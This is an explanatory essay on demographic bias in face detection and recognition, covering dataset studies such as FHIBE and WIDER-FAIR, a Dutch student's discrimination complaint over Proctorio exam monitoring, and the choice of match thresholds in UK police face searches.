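In *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022) compared detectors with human annotations. They collected 1,200 images containing 1,774 faces and labelled each face for ten attributes, including skin tone, age, lighting and head direction. They ran four detectors on a test set of 200 images with 288 faces.

| Share of faces found, female / male | MTCNN | BlazeFace | DSFD | RetinaFace |
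|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU cut-off 0.5 | 85.5% / 72.8% | 70.9% / 62.1% | 99.1% / 93.5% | 90.6% / 85.8% |
| IoU cut-off 0.6 | 70.9% / 56.2% | 53.0% / 44.4% | 95.7% / 88.8% | 86.3% / 79.9% |

All four detectors did worse on men. There were gaps between skin tones as well. At a cut-off of 0.6, the standard deviation across skin tones was 8.4 percentage points for MTCNN, 7.0 for RetinaFace and 5.9 for BlazeFace. (With only two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap, so these figures look smaller than the differences behind them.)

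When Mittal and colleagues looked at the pictures, though, they saw that DSFD and RetinaFace had found the faces well. The detectors had drawn tighter boxes than the annotators, as in the example with the hair. They reproduce an image containing small male faces and say that such cases severely lowered the score for men. A few group photographs could have that effect in a test set of 288 faces.

This probably does not explain the whole gap. They also retrained part of MTCNN on their other 1,000 images, which raised its score at a cut-off of 0.6 to 94.9% for women and 77.5% for men. Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to draw boxes as loosely as the annotators did. If loose boxes had been the only problem, retraining should have narrowed the gap, but it grew from 14.7 points to 17.4. Training on equal numbers of men and women left the gap at 16.8 points.

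Mittal and colleagues are cautious about attributing these differences to sex or skin tone. MTCNN found 66% of faces seen from the front at that cut-off but only 36% of profiles, and both MTCNN and BlazeFace failed on black-and-white pictures. If one group appears more often in profile or in black-and-white photographs, a detector will miss more of its members because of the pose or the type of picture. Those people are no better off, but the remedy is different from the one for a bias tied to sex or skin tone.

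### Sony's FHIBE

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduces FHIBE, a dataset meant to make such causes easier to separate. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Everyone pictured agreed to take part, was paid, and reported their own pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Annotators drew the face boxes by WIDER FACE's rules. The images alone cost nearly $308,500, which helps explain why most researchers have taken theirs from the web.

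When Sony's specialists redrew a sample of the boxes, the new boxes had an average IoU of 0.98 with the originals. This suggests that people can agree very closely on where a face ends when written instructions specify which parts to include, but it does not show that forehead, chin and cheeks are the right parts for every purpose.

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* reports results for two detectors on FHIBE and two older datasets in its supplementary tables. The score is recall averaged over ten IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. A detector that found every face with an IoU slightly above 0.80 would pass seven of the ten cut-offs and score 0.70, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a detector missed many faces.

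| | MTCNN, darker / lighter skin | RetinaFace, darker / lighter skin | MTCNN, female / male | RetinaFace, female / male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.44 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.43 |
| WIDER FACE | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.69 |
| FHIBE | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.81 / 0.79 |

The skin-tone columns compare the darkest and lightest of six tones, except for COCO, which has only "dark" and "light". For FHIBE, the sex columns compare people who use the pronoun "she" with people who use "he".

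On FHIBE, MTCNN scored highest, at 0.72, on the second-lightest skin tone and did worse on the darkest. RetinaFace scored 0.79 or 0.80 on all six tones. Both detectors were tested on the same photographs and annotated boxes, so dim lighting and the annotators' conventions are unlikely to fully explain MTCNN's gap. A gap of that size is evidently avoidable, but the reason RetinaFace avoided it is harder to identify because the two detectors differ in both design and training data.

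An average over cut-offs also does not show whether a detector misses people or outlines them badly. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) separated the two for a program that detects whole people instead of faces. At a cut-off of 0.5, the program found 98.4% of people with the lightest skin and 96.5% of those with the darkest. At 0.75, the figures were 85.0% and 80.4%. More than half of the larger gap therefore came from people the program found but boxed imprecisely. If the same is true of MTCNN, its gap matters less to somebody who only wants the camera to detect them.

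Xiang and colleagues also traced part of RetinaFace's poorer performance on men to baldness, since a bald head gives the detector fewer cues to where the face ends. Women in the dataset who had no visible hair usually wore a close-fitting head covering, which kept the outline clear. A developer who knew only that the detector did worse on men might have collected more pictures of men, when pictures of bald people would have been more useful.

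Across Sony's tests of several kinds of software, people with darker skin and African ancestry were more often among the groups with the worst results. But when Xiang and colleagues grouped people by pronouns, skin tone and ancestry together, the face detector MTCNN did best on women with fairly light skin and African ancestry and worst on men with medium skin and European ancestry. RetinaFace, another face detector, did worst on men with fairly light skin and African ancestry.

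### WIDER-FAIR and the faces it leaves out

In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (June 2026) added labels for sex and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Indian and White) to the WIDER FACE photographs. The labels record how a person looked to the annotator, and about 71% of the dataset is labelled White. They trained a version of YOLO on these images three times and averaged the results. Its recall was clearly lower for Black faces than for the other three groups, even though they had matched the test images for difficulty across groups.

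They then removed one group at a time from the training images, keeping the total number of images the same, and tested on all four groups. The table shows recall averaged over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.65.

| Group removed from training | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.915 | 0.895 |
| Black | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.900 |
| Indian | 0.908 | 0.865 | 0.920 | 0.894 |

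Removing Black faces from the training data lowered recall for Black people by two or three points compared with the other two rows, and it produced the largest spread between groups. Moussi and colleagues conclude that Black faces need to be in the training data. The results support this, but Black faces had the lowest recall even when the training data included them. The detector still did best on Asian faces after training on none, and its recall for Indian faces was as high without Indian faces in the training data as in any other row. A shortage of examples therefore explains at most part of the gap, which is some evidence against LeCun's view that bias in such systems comes from the data. The White majority in the training images could still matter if Asian and Indian faces are closer to White ones in the features the detector relies on.

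How much the gap can be trusted depends on which images Moussi and colleagues left out. They removed an image if any face in it had the highest level of blur or occlusion, or took up less than 0.15% of the picture. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, that threshold is a face of about 39 by 39 pixels, whereas WIDER FACE includes faces down to about 10 pixels. They also removed an image if the annotator could not assign one of its faces to a group, or if a person in it belonged to none of the four groups, as with Native Americans. About half of WIDER FACE's images remained.

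They had a good reason, which was to rule out the possibility that the detector did worse on one group because its pictures happened to be blurrier. But the result therefore describes only the easier half of the photographs. If darker faces are harder to make out in poor light, the annotator would have marked more of them as undetermined, and removing them would hide some of the failures that users like Cryer complain about. The gap across all of WIDER FACE could well be larger, but it could also be smaller, because tiny faces may be about equally hard to find whoever they belong to.

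Moussi and colleagues repeatedly stress that one person labelled everything. Random mistakes in assigning people to groups would tend to shrink the measured gap, since each group would contain some members of the others, but a systematic mistake could enlarge it. For example, if the annotator tended to see people in dim pictures as Black, the "Black" group would contain more dim pictures, and its lower recall would be partly due to the lighting. Two photographs of Barack Obama in the dataset show the risk, because his skin looks quite different in each.

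To check the labels, the researchers used a face recognition program to turn each face into a list of numbers and tested whether similar faces had the same label. Most did, which is evidence that the annotator was consistent, but the test used the clearest images, where the annotator was least likely to make mistakes. It would be a better test to have a second annotator label a few hundred of the dim and difficult images.

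### Sex and skin colour

Moussi and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether face detectors work better on women or men. Mittal and colleagues found that detectors did better on women, while a 2021 study by Menezes and colleagues found the opposite. Moussi and colleagues report that the studies agree on skin colour, with detectors tending to do worse on darker-skinned people.

More recent evidence weakens the contrast. WIDER-FAIR's detector had a recall of 0.76 for women and 0.73 for men, and in Sony's results women did better in all six comparisons in the table above. Dooley and colleagues also found more errors for people who looked masculine. Menezes and colleagues' study is increasingly an exception. The skin colour finding is also less uniform than it looks, since RetinaFace showed no gap on FHIBE and both detectors did slightly better on dark skin in COCO.

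Results for a particular detector vary between studies too. *FairDeFace* (2025), which tests methods for disguising faces in photographs, needed a detector that would not add its own bias. It found MTCNN the least biased, although this was the detector with a skin-tone gap on FHIBE. A detector from OpenCV, a free software library, consistently did worse on Black people and on men, and worst on Black men. RetinaFace found only 28% of the faces in one dataset but nearly all of those in the others.

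Some of this disagreement must come from pose, picture quality and how the boxes are drawn. Xiang and colleagues investigated one such conflict in the detection of whole people, where results were better for darker skin on FHIBE and for lighter skin on FACET. When they compared only pictures in which most of the body was visible, one detector they examined showed no significant difference between skin tones on FHIBE.

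Across studies with different methods, detectors miss darker-skinned people more often and seldom do clearly better on them, so the gaps do not cancel out. But a buyer cannot infer from this how a particular detector will perform on darker-skinned people. The only way to find out is to test it on the kinds of pictures it will process in use.

### Clear cases

Vagueness about what counts as a face is a weak defence of a detector, because most of the faces people complain about are clear cases. The defence would be that if researchers cannot agree on how small, hidden or blurred a face can be, there may be no fact about how many faces a detector has missed, and so none about which people it works less well for. But a two-metre man is tall even if there may be no answer to whether a 180-centimetre man is, and Cryer's face is just as clear a case.

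Not every face that detectors miss is clearly a face in the photograph, because many are tiny faces in a crowd. Half the faces in the WIDER FACE dataset are between 10 and 50 pixels high, and none of the detectors that Yang and colleagues tested in 2015 scored above 12% on faces that small. Even these are often not borderline cases in the full sense, because a sharper photograph would show whether they are faces.

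In several studies, the gap between groups remains after doubtful faces are removed, which is evidence against blaming it on vagueness about what counts as a face. Moussi and colleagues removed the most blurred, hidden and tiny faces before measuring recall, and it was still lower for Black people. Excluding those faces makes their study a weaker estimate of how often detectors fail in general, but a better test of whether vagueness explains the gap. FHIBE includes only pictures with a visible head and at least three identifiable features, yet MTCNN still did worse on the darkest skin.

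*Evaluation of Human and Machine Face Detection* (2021) tested nine detectors, including three commercial services, on pictures of people with a distinctive appearance. All nine were highly accurate on the usual benchmarks, but none was as accurate on these pictures. Unusual faces still count as faces, but the benchmarks contained too few of them to reveal the failure.

A better defence is that a dim photograph may not contain enough information to find a dark face, even if someone in the room could see it clearly. The failure would then come from missing information rather than from vagueness about what counts as a face. This defence does not help HP. Sandvig and colleagues report that the company quickly corrected the fault with a software update, so the camera must already have been recording enough information.

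The information in a photograph also depends on choices people make. Sandvig and colleagues cite the film historian Richard Dyer, who found that early photographers chose their chemicals, apertures and lighting to render white faces well. As late as the 1970s, the 3M Corporation graded videotape with a pale orange test signal named "skin". Camera makers today also decide which skin tones their cameras should record well.

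The vagueness of the task does excuse some gaps between groups. A gap that appears only at a strict IoU cut-off, or only because annotators drew loose boxes around small faces, may be weak evidence of whether a detector finds people. For each group, an audit could first report how many clear faces the detector missed altogether, and then separately how precisely it placed its boxes. The first figure is the one that would matter to Cryer, or to a student whose exam software cannot find her face.

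## A student's complaint about face detection in online exams

During the pandemic, students at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam took most of their exams at home while a program called Proctorio monitored them through their webcams. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics, said that Proctorio often failed to detect her face. According to the WIRED article *This Student Is Taking On ‘Biased’ Exam Software* (2023), the only solution she found was to shine an Ikea floor lamp at herself from uncomfortably close. She did this in ten exams, starting with her first in September 2020. In October 2022 she took the lamp to a hearing at the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, where she had filed a discrimination complaint against the university.

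The two sides disagreed about why she had trouble with the software, and the outcome depended largely on who had to prove the reason.

### What happened when the software missed a face

Students had to pass a webcam check before they could see the exam questions. Pocornie received messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", according to PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), a translation of the Institute's press release. She also lost access to the questions several times during an exam and had to log in again. Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws* adds that a student who fails the check is connected to a support agent by live chat.

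The program keeps checking for a face after the exam starts. ATI's *Does Proctorio use facial recognition?*, a help page from a company that runs nursing exams, explains that if no face appears for a set period, this indicates the candidate has looked away or left. The page also confirms that Proctorio detects faces but does not recognise them, though news reports often confuse the two. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the construct is leaving the exam, and a failed detection stands for it. That works only if the detector finds every student who is still there. When it misses one, Proctorio flags the student to the instructor, as The Verge's *Students of color are getting flagged to their teachers* (2021) points out. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) notes that instructors often receive such cases as "suspicious" and have to review them by hand.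 An instructor who watches the recording can clear the student, but the student has to finish the exam without knowing whether that will happen.

Pocornie said she was afraid of being thrown out of the exam if she switched off the lamp. She also believes the software lowered her grades, which were significantly worse than those she earned at the same time on a second master's course in Maastricht. The comparison is weak evidence, because the Maastricht course used coursework instead of monitored exams, and some students do better at coursework.

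### Satheesan's test

Proctorio had said it knew of "fewer than five" cases in which race caused problems with face recognition. Lucy Satheesan, a software researcher studying at a college that used Proctorio, doubted this and examined the code of its browser extension in 2021. Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* reports that the extension's face detection files had the same names as those in OpenCV, the free software library whose detector did worse on Black people in *FairDeFace*. Satheesan showed that the extension's detection models and OpenCV's gave identical results on the same faces. A security researcher consulted by Motherboard reproduced her analysis.

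She then ran the models on pictures containing nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a dataset labelled by ethnic group.

| Group shown in the image | Images in which the models found no face |
|---|---|
| Black | 57% |
| Middle Eastern | 41% |
| White | 40% |
| East Asian | 37% |
| Southeast Asian or Indian | 35% |
| Latinx | 33% |

When Motherboard asked whether Proctorio used OpenCV's models, a spokesperson sent a link to its software licences. The company later responded in two blog posts, both titled *Setting the Record Straight*. In the one on OpenCV, it concedes that OpenCV's default models may be biased and that it ships them with its product. It says it also has its own models, trained on webcam images balanced by perceived gender, skin tone and age. It adds that people who claim to have tested Proctorio's models almost certainly used outdated files or decoys. Satheesan's figures therefore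 apply to Proctorio only if the program relied on the models she tested. Matching file names make this likely but do not prove it.

The other post, Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight* on FairFace, objects that the pictures include children, cartoons, side views and people hiding their faces, and that none came from a webcam. The high failure rate for white faces supports this objection, because universities could hardly have used Proctorio if it had missed 40% of white students at their desks.

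But poor pictures can explain why the models did worse on Black faces only if more of the poor pictures show Black people. Suppose that 30 of every 100 pictures in each group are unsuitable and the models fail on all of them. Of the other 70 in each group, the models miss 10 white faces (14%) and 27 Black faces (39%). Removing the unsuitable pictures would then widen the gap from 17 percentage points to 24.

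The broadcaster RTL Nieuws ran its own test in October 2023, after Proctorio refused to show it an audit that the company said had found no significant bias. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023), Black faces again had the worst results. Proctorio again objected that the images did not come from webcams. The company could have answered both tests by publishing the audit, including the pictures used in it or at least a description of them.

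### Who had to prove what

Pocornie alleged indirect discrimination. Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues explain in *From data subjects to data suspects* that under Dutch law this means a rule or practice that looks neutral but particularly harms people of, for example, one race, even if nobody intends the harm. Requiring every student to pass the same webcam check would be indirect discrimination if the check worked worse for Black students and the university could not justify using it.

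In most legal disputes, the person who makes a claim has to prove it. A student without access to the software can't do that, so discrimination law first requires her only to present facts that make discrimination plausible. The burden of proof then shifts to the other side, which must show that it did not discriminate or that it had a good justification. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that, under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a lack of transparency can itself help to shift the burden. It also warns that people often never find out that an algorithm has put them at a disadvantage, though Pocornie did, through an error message.

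The Institute is a state-funded body that reviews complaints of discrimination. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025) explains that its decisions resemble court judgments but are only advisory. In its interim ruling of December 2022, the Institute found that Pocornie had done enough to shift the burden of proof. Both sides agreed that the software had inconvenienced her several times, and research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. The Institute let her rely on general research because she had no effective way to examine Proctorio herself. This was the first time anyone had persuaded the Institute to presume discrimination by an algorithm.

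The university had offered as evidence the audit that Proctorio had commissioned and its own login records. The Institute discounted the audit because it was not public. The login records did not adequately compare Pocornie with other students. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti cheating software could be racist says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the university had not given the other students' average login time. The university now had ten weeks to provide better evidence.

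The university responded with a statistical report by one of its own professors. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, analysed the report for Pocornie's side and argued that it did not show that the software was free of discrimination, according to the group's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023).

On 17 October 2023 the Institute accepted the university's case. According to the ruling, quoted in Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023), the university had shown that Pocornie had no more problems than other students, and that her problems had causes such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. The Institute added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations.

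It also did not blame the university for failing to have the software tested in advance. According to Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*, it accepted that the university, under pressure from the pandemic, had relied on what Proctorio told it. Giannopoulou and colleagues are stricter, holding that universities must make sure such software does not unduly disadvantage any students before they introduce it.

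Pocornie won on the handling of her complaint. The student ombudsman declined to deal with it and did not refer her to the right office, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023), and the university did not take it up for seven months. Ad Valvas reports that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. In its statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam admits only to a lack of sufficient care. The university apologised and promised to review its complaint procedures and reconsider remote exams. The Institute cannot impose fines or award damages.

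### Group averages and one student

Naomi Appelman chairs the Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie. She said the ruling showed how hard it is to prove that an algorithm discriminates, despite "overwhelming" scientific evidence that face detection works less well on dark skin. The Institute had accepted that evidence as a reason to investigate, but the evidence could not show what had happened to Pocornie because it described average differences between groups.

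By Satheesan's figures, the models missed 57 of every 100 Black faces, and would have missed 40 at the white failure rate. The gap therefore accounts for 17 of the 57 misses, or 30%. If we knew only that the models had missed a Black student's face, we would have to conclude that they would probably have missed a white student's too. But if 30 of every 100 pictures were unsuitable, as in the example above, the gap accounts for 17 of the 27 misses on the good pictures, or 63%. In that case, when the models missed a Black student's face in a good picture, they would probably have detected a white student's. Both percentages assume that darker skin never makes a face easier to detect. Even the right percentage for webcam pictures would describe an average Black student, not one with Pocornie's room, camera and glasses.

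Equal failure rates would not have settled the matter in the university's favour either. Suppose two groups of 100 students each take ten exams, and each group has 50 failed checks. In one group, 50 students fail once each, while in the other the same five students fail every time, perhaps because they have the darkest skin. An audit comparing the groups would find a 5% failure rate in both and no bias.

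It was therefore right to ask for evidence about Pocornie herself, but login records are poor evidence. Proctorio says that she got into each of 15 exams (ten, according to the WIRED article) within a minute, apart from one delay of two minutes. Those times would be good evidence if she had sat in ordinary light, but she says she was using the lamp, and a student whom the software detects only under a lamp can also log in quickly once it is on. The finding that she had no more problems than other students is compatible with her complaint that she needed a lamp and they didn't.

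The explanation about her glasses has a similar weakness. Proctorio says that during the delayed login she told its support agent that her glasses were the problem, and that she passed after adjusting or removing them. This shows that the glasses contributed, but it doesn't rule out an effect of her skin colour. In the earlier example, the detector needs a contrast of 40 units between cheek and eye. If glare from glasses removes 25 units, a lighter-skinned student with a contrast of 120 drops to 95 and passes, while a darker-skinned student with a contrast of 60 drops to 35 and fails. The darker-skinned student passes once she takes off her glasses, so the failure is attributed to them, even though the lighter-skinned student can pass while wearing the same pair.

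A poor connection could well explain why she had to restart during exams, and the university's case looks stronger on that point. It is less likely to explain a "face not found" message, since Proctorio says its software processes images on the student's own computer.

A direct test would have been more informative than either side's statistics. Pocornie and a white student could each have sat at her desk and used the same webcam and the university's version of Proctorio, with the lamp on and off and with glasses on and off. If only Pocornie had needed the lamp, the result would have been nearly as conclusive as a driver's proof that a shorter route exists. Proctorio would have had to keep the old version and let somebody run it.

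### What EU law requires of exam monitoring

Equality law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, both apply to exam software. The GDPR requires a university to have a legal basis for monitoring students and to tell them how the monitoring works. Regulators and courts have applied it unevenly. Giannopoulou and colleagues compared eight decisions on exam monitoring and found that Italian and Portuguese regulators had ruled against universities whose software automatically flagged suspicious behaviour, while Dutch courts had allowed similar software. The decisions rarely examined discrimination.

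Annex III of the EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems for monitoring and detecting forbidden behaviour by students during tests as high-risk, which appears to cover a program that flags a missing face. The supplier will have to check its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and tell the university how accurate the system is, including for particular groups where appropriate. The university will have to keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it.

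These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply to exam monitoring from 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on most software that infers students' emotions already applies.

Under the new rules, a university would have less excuse for relying on a supplier's assurance that an unpublished audit had found no bias. But the Act does not set a maximum gap between groups or specify which pictures a supplier must test on, so the argument over FairFace could easily recur. The logs would help a future complainant only if they recorded more than Pocornie's did, such as how brightly lit the student's face was when the software finally detected it.

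## Police face searches and the choice of a match threshold

Proctorio's software only had to detect a face, whereas British police use face recognition to find out who somebody is. Everyone agrees what it means for two photographs to show the same person, and any two either do or don't. An investigator who can't tell can often find out by checking where the suspect was on the day. People still dispute whether these searches are fair, and much of the dispute is about the match threshold, a number that somebody has to choose.

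### How a search works

The Police National Database contains about 19 million photographs of people whom the police have detained. Forces across the UK run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the search software. (The Home Office is the ministry responsible for the police.)

A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, which may come from CCTV, a doorbell camera, a phone or social media. Cognitec software scores each custody photograph for its similarity to the probe and lists the highest scorers. The police can limit the length of this list and set a threshold that a photograph's score must exceed to appear on it. A trained operator then compares the listed faces with the probe by eye. If one seems to match, the operator passes it to the investigating officer, who must check it again and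 look for other evidence before acting. Officially, the result is intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up, and not evidence.

The police have good reasons to want such a tool. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a study by South Wales Police in which identifying someone took around fourteen days without these searches and typically minutes with them. The force also used face recognition on CCTV images to find Craig Walters, who had followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Officers arrested him within 48 hours, and he is now serving a life sentence.

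These searches are called "retrospective" because they take place after the event. Some forces also use live face recognition, in which street cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, found that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it by March 2026.

### The laboratory test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test Cognitec's software, and published the results in December 2025. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers, recruited from the police cadets and agencies for actors and extras. Each supplied about ten photographs, including mugshots, phone pictures and selfies.

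The researchers placed one mugshot of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. They used the volunteers' other 3,513 photographs as probes, so each search had a true match. They then searched with all 3,914 of the volunteers' photographs after removing the volunteer's own mugshot, so anyone the software returned was someone else.

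The researchers knew who was in the volunteers' photographs, so no annotator had to judge whether two faces matched. They could measure recall (the share of searches with a true match that returned it) and the false positive rate (the share of searches without a true match that returned somebody). Each search involves about 180,000 comparisons, and one chance resemblance is enough to produce a false positive.

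With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, with practically no gap between groups. It ranked the right person second in two of the remaining searches and could not process the photograph in the third. But without a threshold, a search for someone who isn't in the database also returns a list, made up entirely of other people. A threshold shortens that list, but gaps between groups appear when it is applied.

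| Threshold | True matches found: Black / white / Asian | False positives: everyone | False positives: Black women / white women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 86.9% / 91.3% / 97.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.8% / 96.9% / 99.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% / 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.2% / 98.7% / 99.4% | 2.7% | 9.9% / 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% / 99.1% / 100% | 13.1% | 38.5% / 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% / 99.7% / 100% | 32.6% | 71.6% / 14.9% |

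At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who wasn't among the reference photographs returned a stranger 9.9% of the time, against 0.1% for a white woman. Skin colour alone does not explain this, since the rate for Black men was 0.4%. For Asian men it was 5.3%, higher than the 3.0% for Asian women. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

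Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes every false positive, and therefore the gap in false positives between groups. But the software then misses some true matches, and its miss rate is higher for Black people. It found 87% of their true matches, compared with 91% for white people and 98% for Asian people. For Black men alone the figure was 83%.

The headline finding was that, at a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was almost 100 times higher for Black women than for white women. That ratio is imprecise because white women accounted for roughly 800 of the searches, so their 0.1% rate represents about one false positive, and a second would have halved the ratio. The existence of a gap is much more certain. The standard error for Black women was 2.6 percentage points, which puts their true rate under these conditions between about 5% and 15%.

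The ratio between groups' false positive rates is also a poor guide to which threshold is fairest. At a threshold of 0.7, the rate for Black women is only about five times the rate for white women, but seven in ten searches for Black women return a stranger. The National Physical Laboratory points out that using a threshold worsens the relative imbalance between groups while reducing false positives for all of them. Choosing the threshold with the smallest ratio would therefore bring more people of every group under suspicion.

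### From 180,000 photographs to 19 million

The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test set, so each search has far more chances to find a lookalike. It also has a different make-up. The test set held equal numbers of Black women and white men, but Black women account for 1% and white men for 69% in the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory cites.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose the database has the same mix as those arrests, and that false positives come only from photographs of people of the same sex and ethnic group. If p is the false positive rate in the test and the database has k times as many photographs of that group, the new rate is

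1 − (1 − p)^k

For Black women, k is about 6, and a rate of 9.9% at threshold 0.8 becomes 49%. For white women, k is about 84, and 0.1% becomes 8%. Both rates are much higher than in the test, but the ratio between them falls from about 100 to about 6. These figures are not predictions, because the formula treats every extra photograph as an independent risk, which overstates the increase if the same few faces keep producing false matches. They do show that the error rates and the gap between them depend on more than the software.

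Picture quality also differs. The volunteers' photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and few doorbell cameras produce images that good. A blurred probe may lower the true match's score, so a threshold that excludes 1% of true matches in the laboratory could exclude many more in police searches.

### Who is harmed, and three tests of "equitable"

When a search returns a stranger, the person in the probe image loses nothing. The stranger may become a suspect. Most false candidates share the probe's sex and ethnic group, so a search for one Black woman mainly puts other Black women at risk. (It is different when an officer photographs somebody in the street and searches for them on the spot, because a false match then falls on the person standing there.)

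The National Physical Laboratory considers only the people in the two sets of photographs, and a missed match does little harm to any of them. This leaves out the victim of the crime and anyone the offender attacks next. They are like the residents of a town on a commuter route, who are harmed by a system they don't use.

The laboratory counts the software as equitable if its performance does not differ between groups, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if the difference is inconsequential for the people affected, given how the police use the system.

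A threshold of 0.9 passes on the first ground for false positives, because there are none. A program that never returned a match would also pass, just as the slowest traffic plan on Pigou's roads gets a perfect score for fairness between drivers. Passing on the second ground depends partly on how many people took part. At 0.85, 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for white women produced false positives, but the researchers judged the variation at that setting too small to be significant. With the same software and ten times as many volunteers, the same gap might well have been significant.

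The third ground is closest to what people care about, but a laboratory test can't settle it. The test excluded the operator and the investigating officer, whose checks are supposed to make a false candidate harmless. People can also reasonably disagree about whether it is inconsequential for a police officer to study someone's face while investigating a rape. Unlike whether two faces match, which is a question of fact, what counts as "equitable" seems to be contested.

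### The people police search for

An error rate for Black women describes searches in which the probe shows a Black woman. The number of Black women wrongly listed also depends on how often the police run such searches. The National Physical Laboratory calculated this number for a threshold of 0.7, first with equal numbers of probes from each group and then with probes in proportion to arrests.

| | Share of false top candidates, equal mix | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates, arrest mix |
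|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| Asian women | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| White women | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69% | 29% |

With an equal mix of people searched for, Black women make up 37% of the strangers at the top of the list and white men 4%. With the arrest mix, white men become the largest group. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect equitability more than bias in the algorithm does. The effect is clearest with no threshold, where changing the mix alone raises white men's share of the top candidates from 13% to 47%.

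This is true of the totals, but the algorithm is still biased. Black women account for 1% of the arrests and 9% of the false candidates, while white men account for 69% and 29%. As with COMPAS, the arrest figures themselves partly reflect where the police patrol and whom they stop. Black people make up 4% of the population of England and Wales, about 10% of the arrests in the table and 25% of the false candidates. Part of that rise comes from policing and part from the software, so replacing the software would correct only the second part.

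### The threshold goes up and comes down

The police knew about the bias more than a year before the public did, according to National Police Chiefs' Council documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that an earlier review by the National Physical Laboratory had found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The council, which coordinates the forces, ordered them to raise the match threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the council reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

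According to the documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias but also made searches much less effective, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The argument for the lower threshold is that a false candidate takes up a few minutes of an operator's time, whereas a missed match may leave a violent offender free. The Home Office adds that trained people check every result. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

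Pete Fussey, a professor who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also said false matches waste police time. The lack of reported arrests is only mildly reassuring, because nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match. The best-known British complaint concerns live cameras instead. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

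The software also makes the operator's check harder, because it selects the faces most like the suspect's from 19 million photographs. An innocent person on the list may therefore look like the suspect even to a careful officer.

To illustrate the choice of threshold with invented numbers, suppose the person is in the database in 300 of 1,000 searches and the laboratory's overall rates apply.

| Threshold | True matches found | True matches missed | Searches that return only strangers |
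|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 297 | 3 | 19 |
| 0.85 | 292 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 276 | 24 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 loses 21 true matches and avoids 19 false positives. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and as with the charge on the road past the school, that can't be decided by measurement. On these figures, though, a threshold of 0.85 avoids nearly all the false positives and loses only a quarter as many true matches. Separate thresholds for each group could narrow the gap further, but an operator would then have to judge an unknown person's sex and ethnicity from a blurred still.

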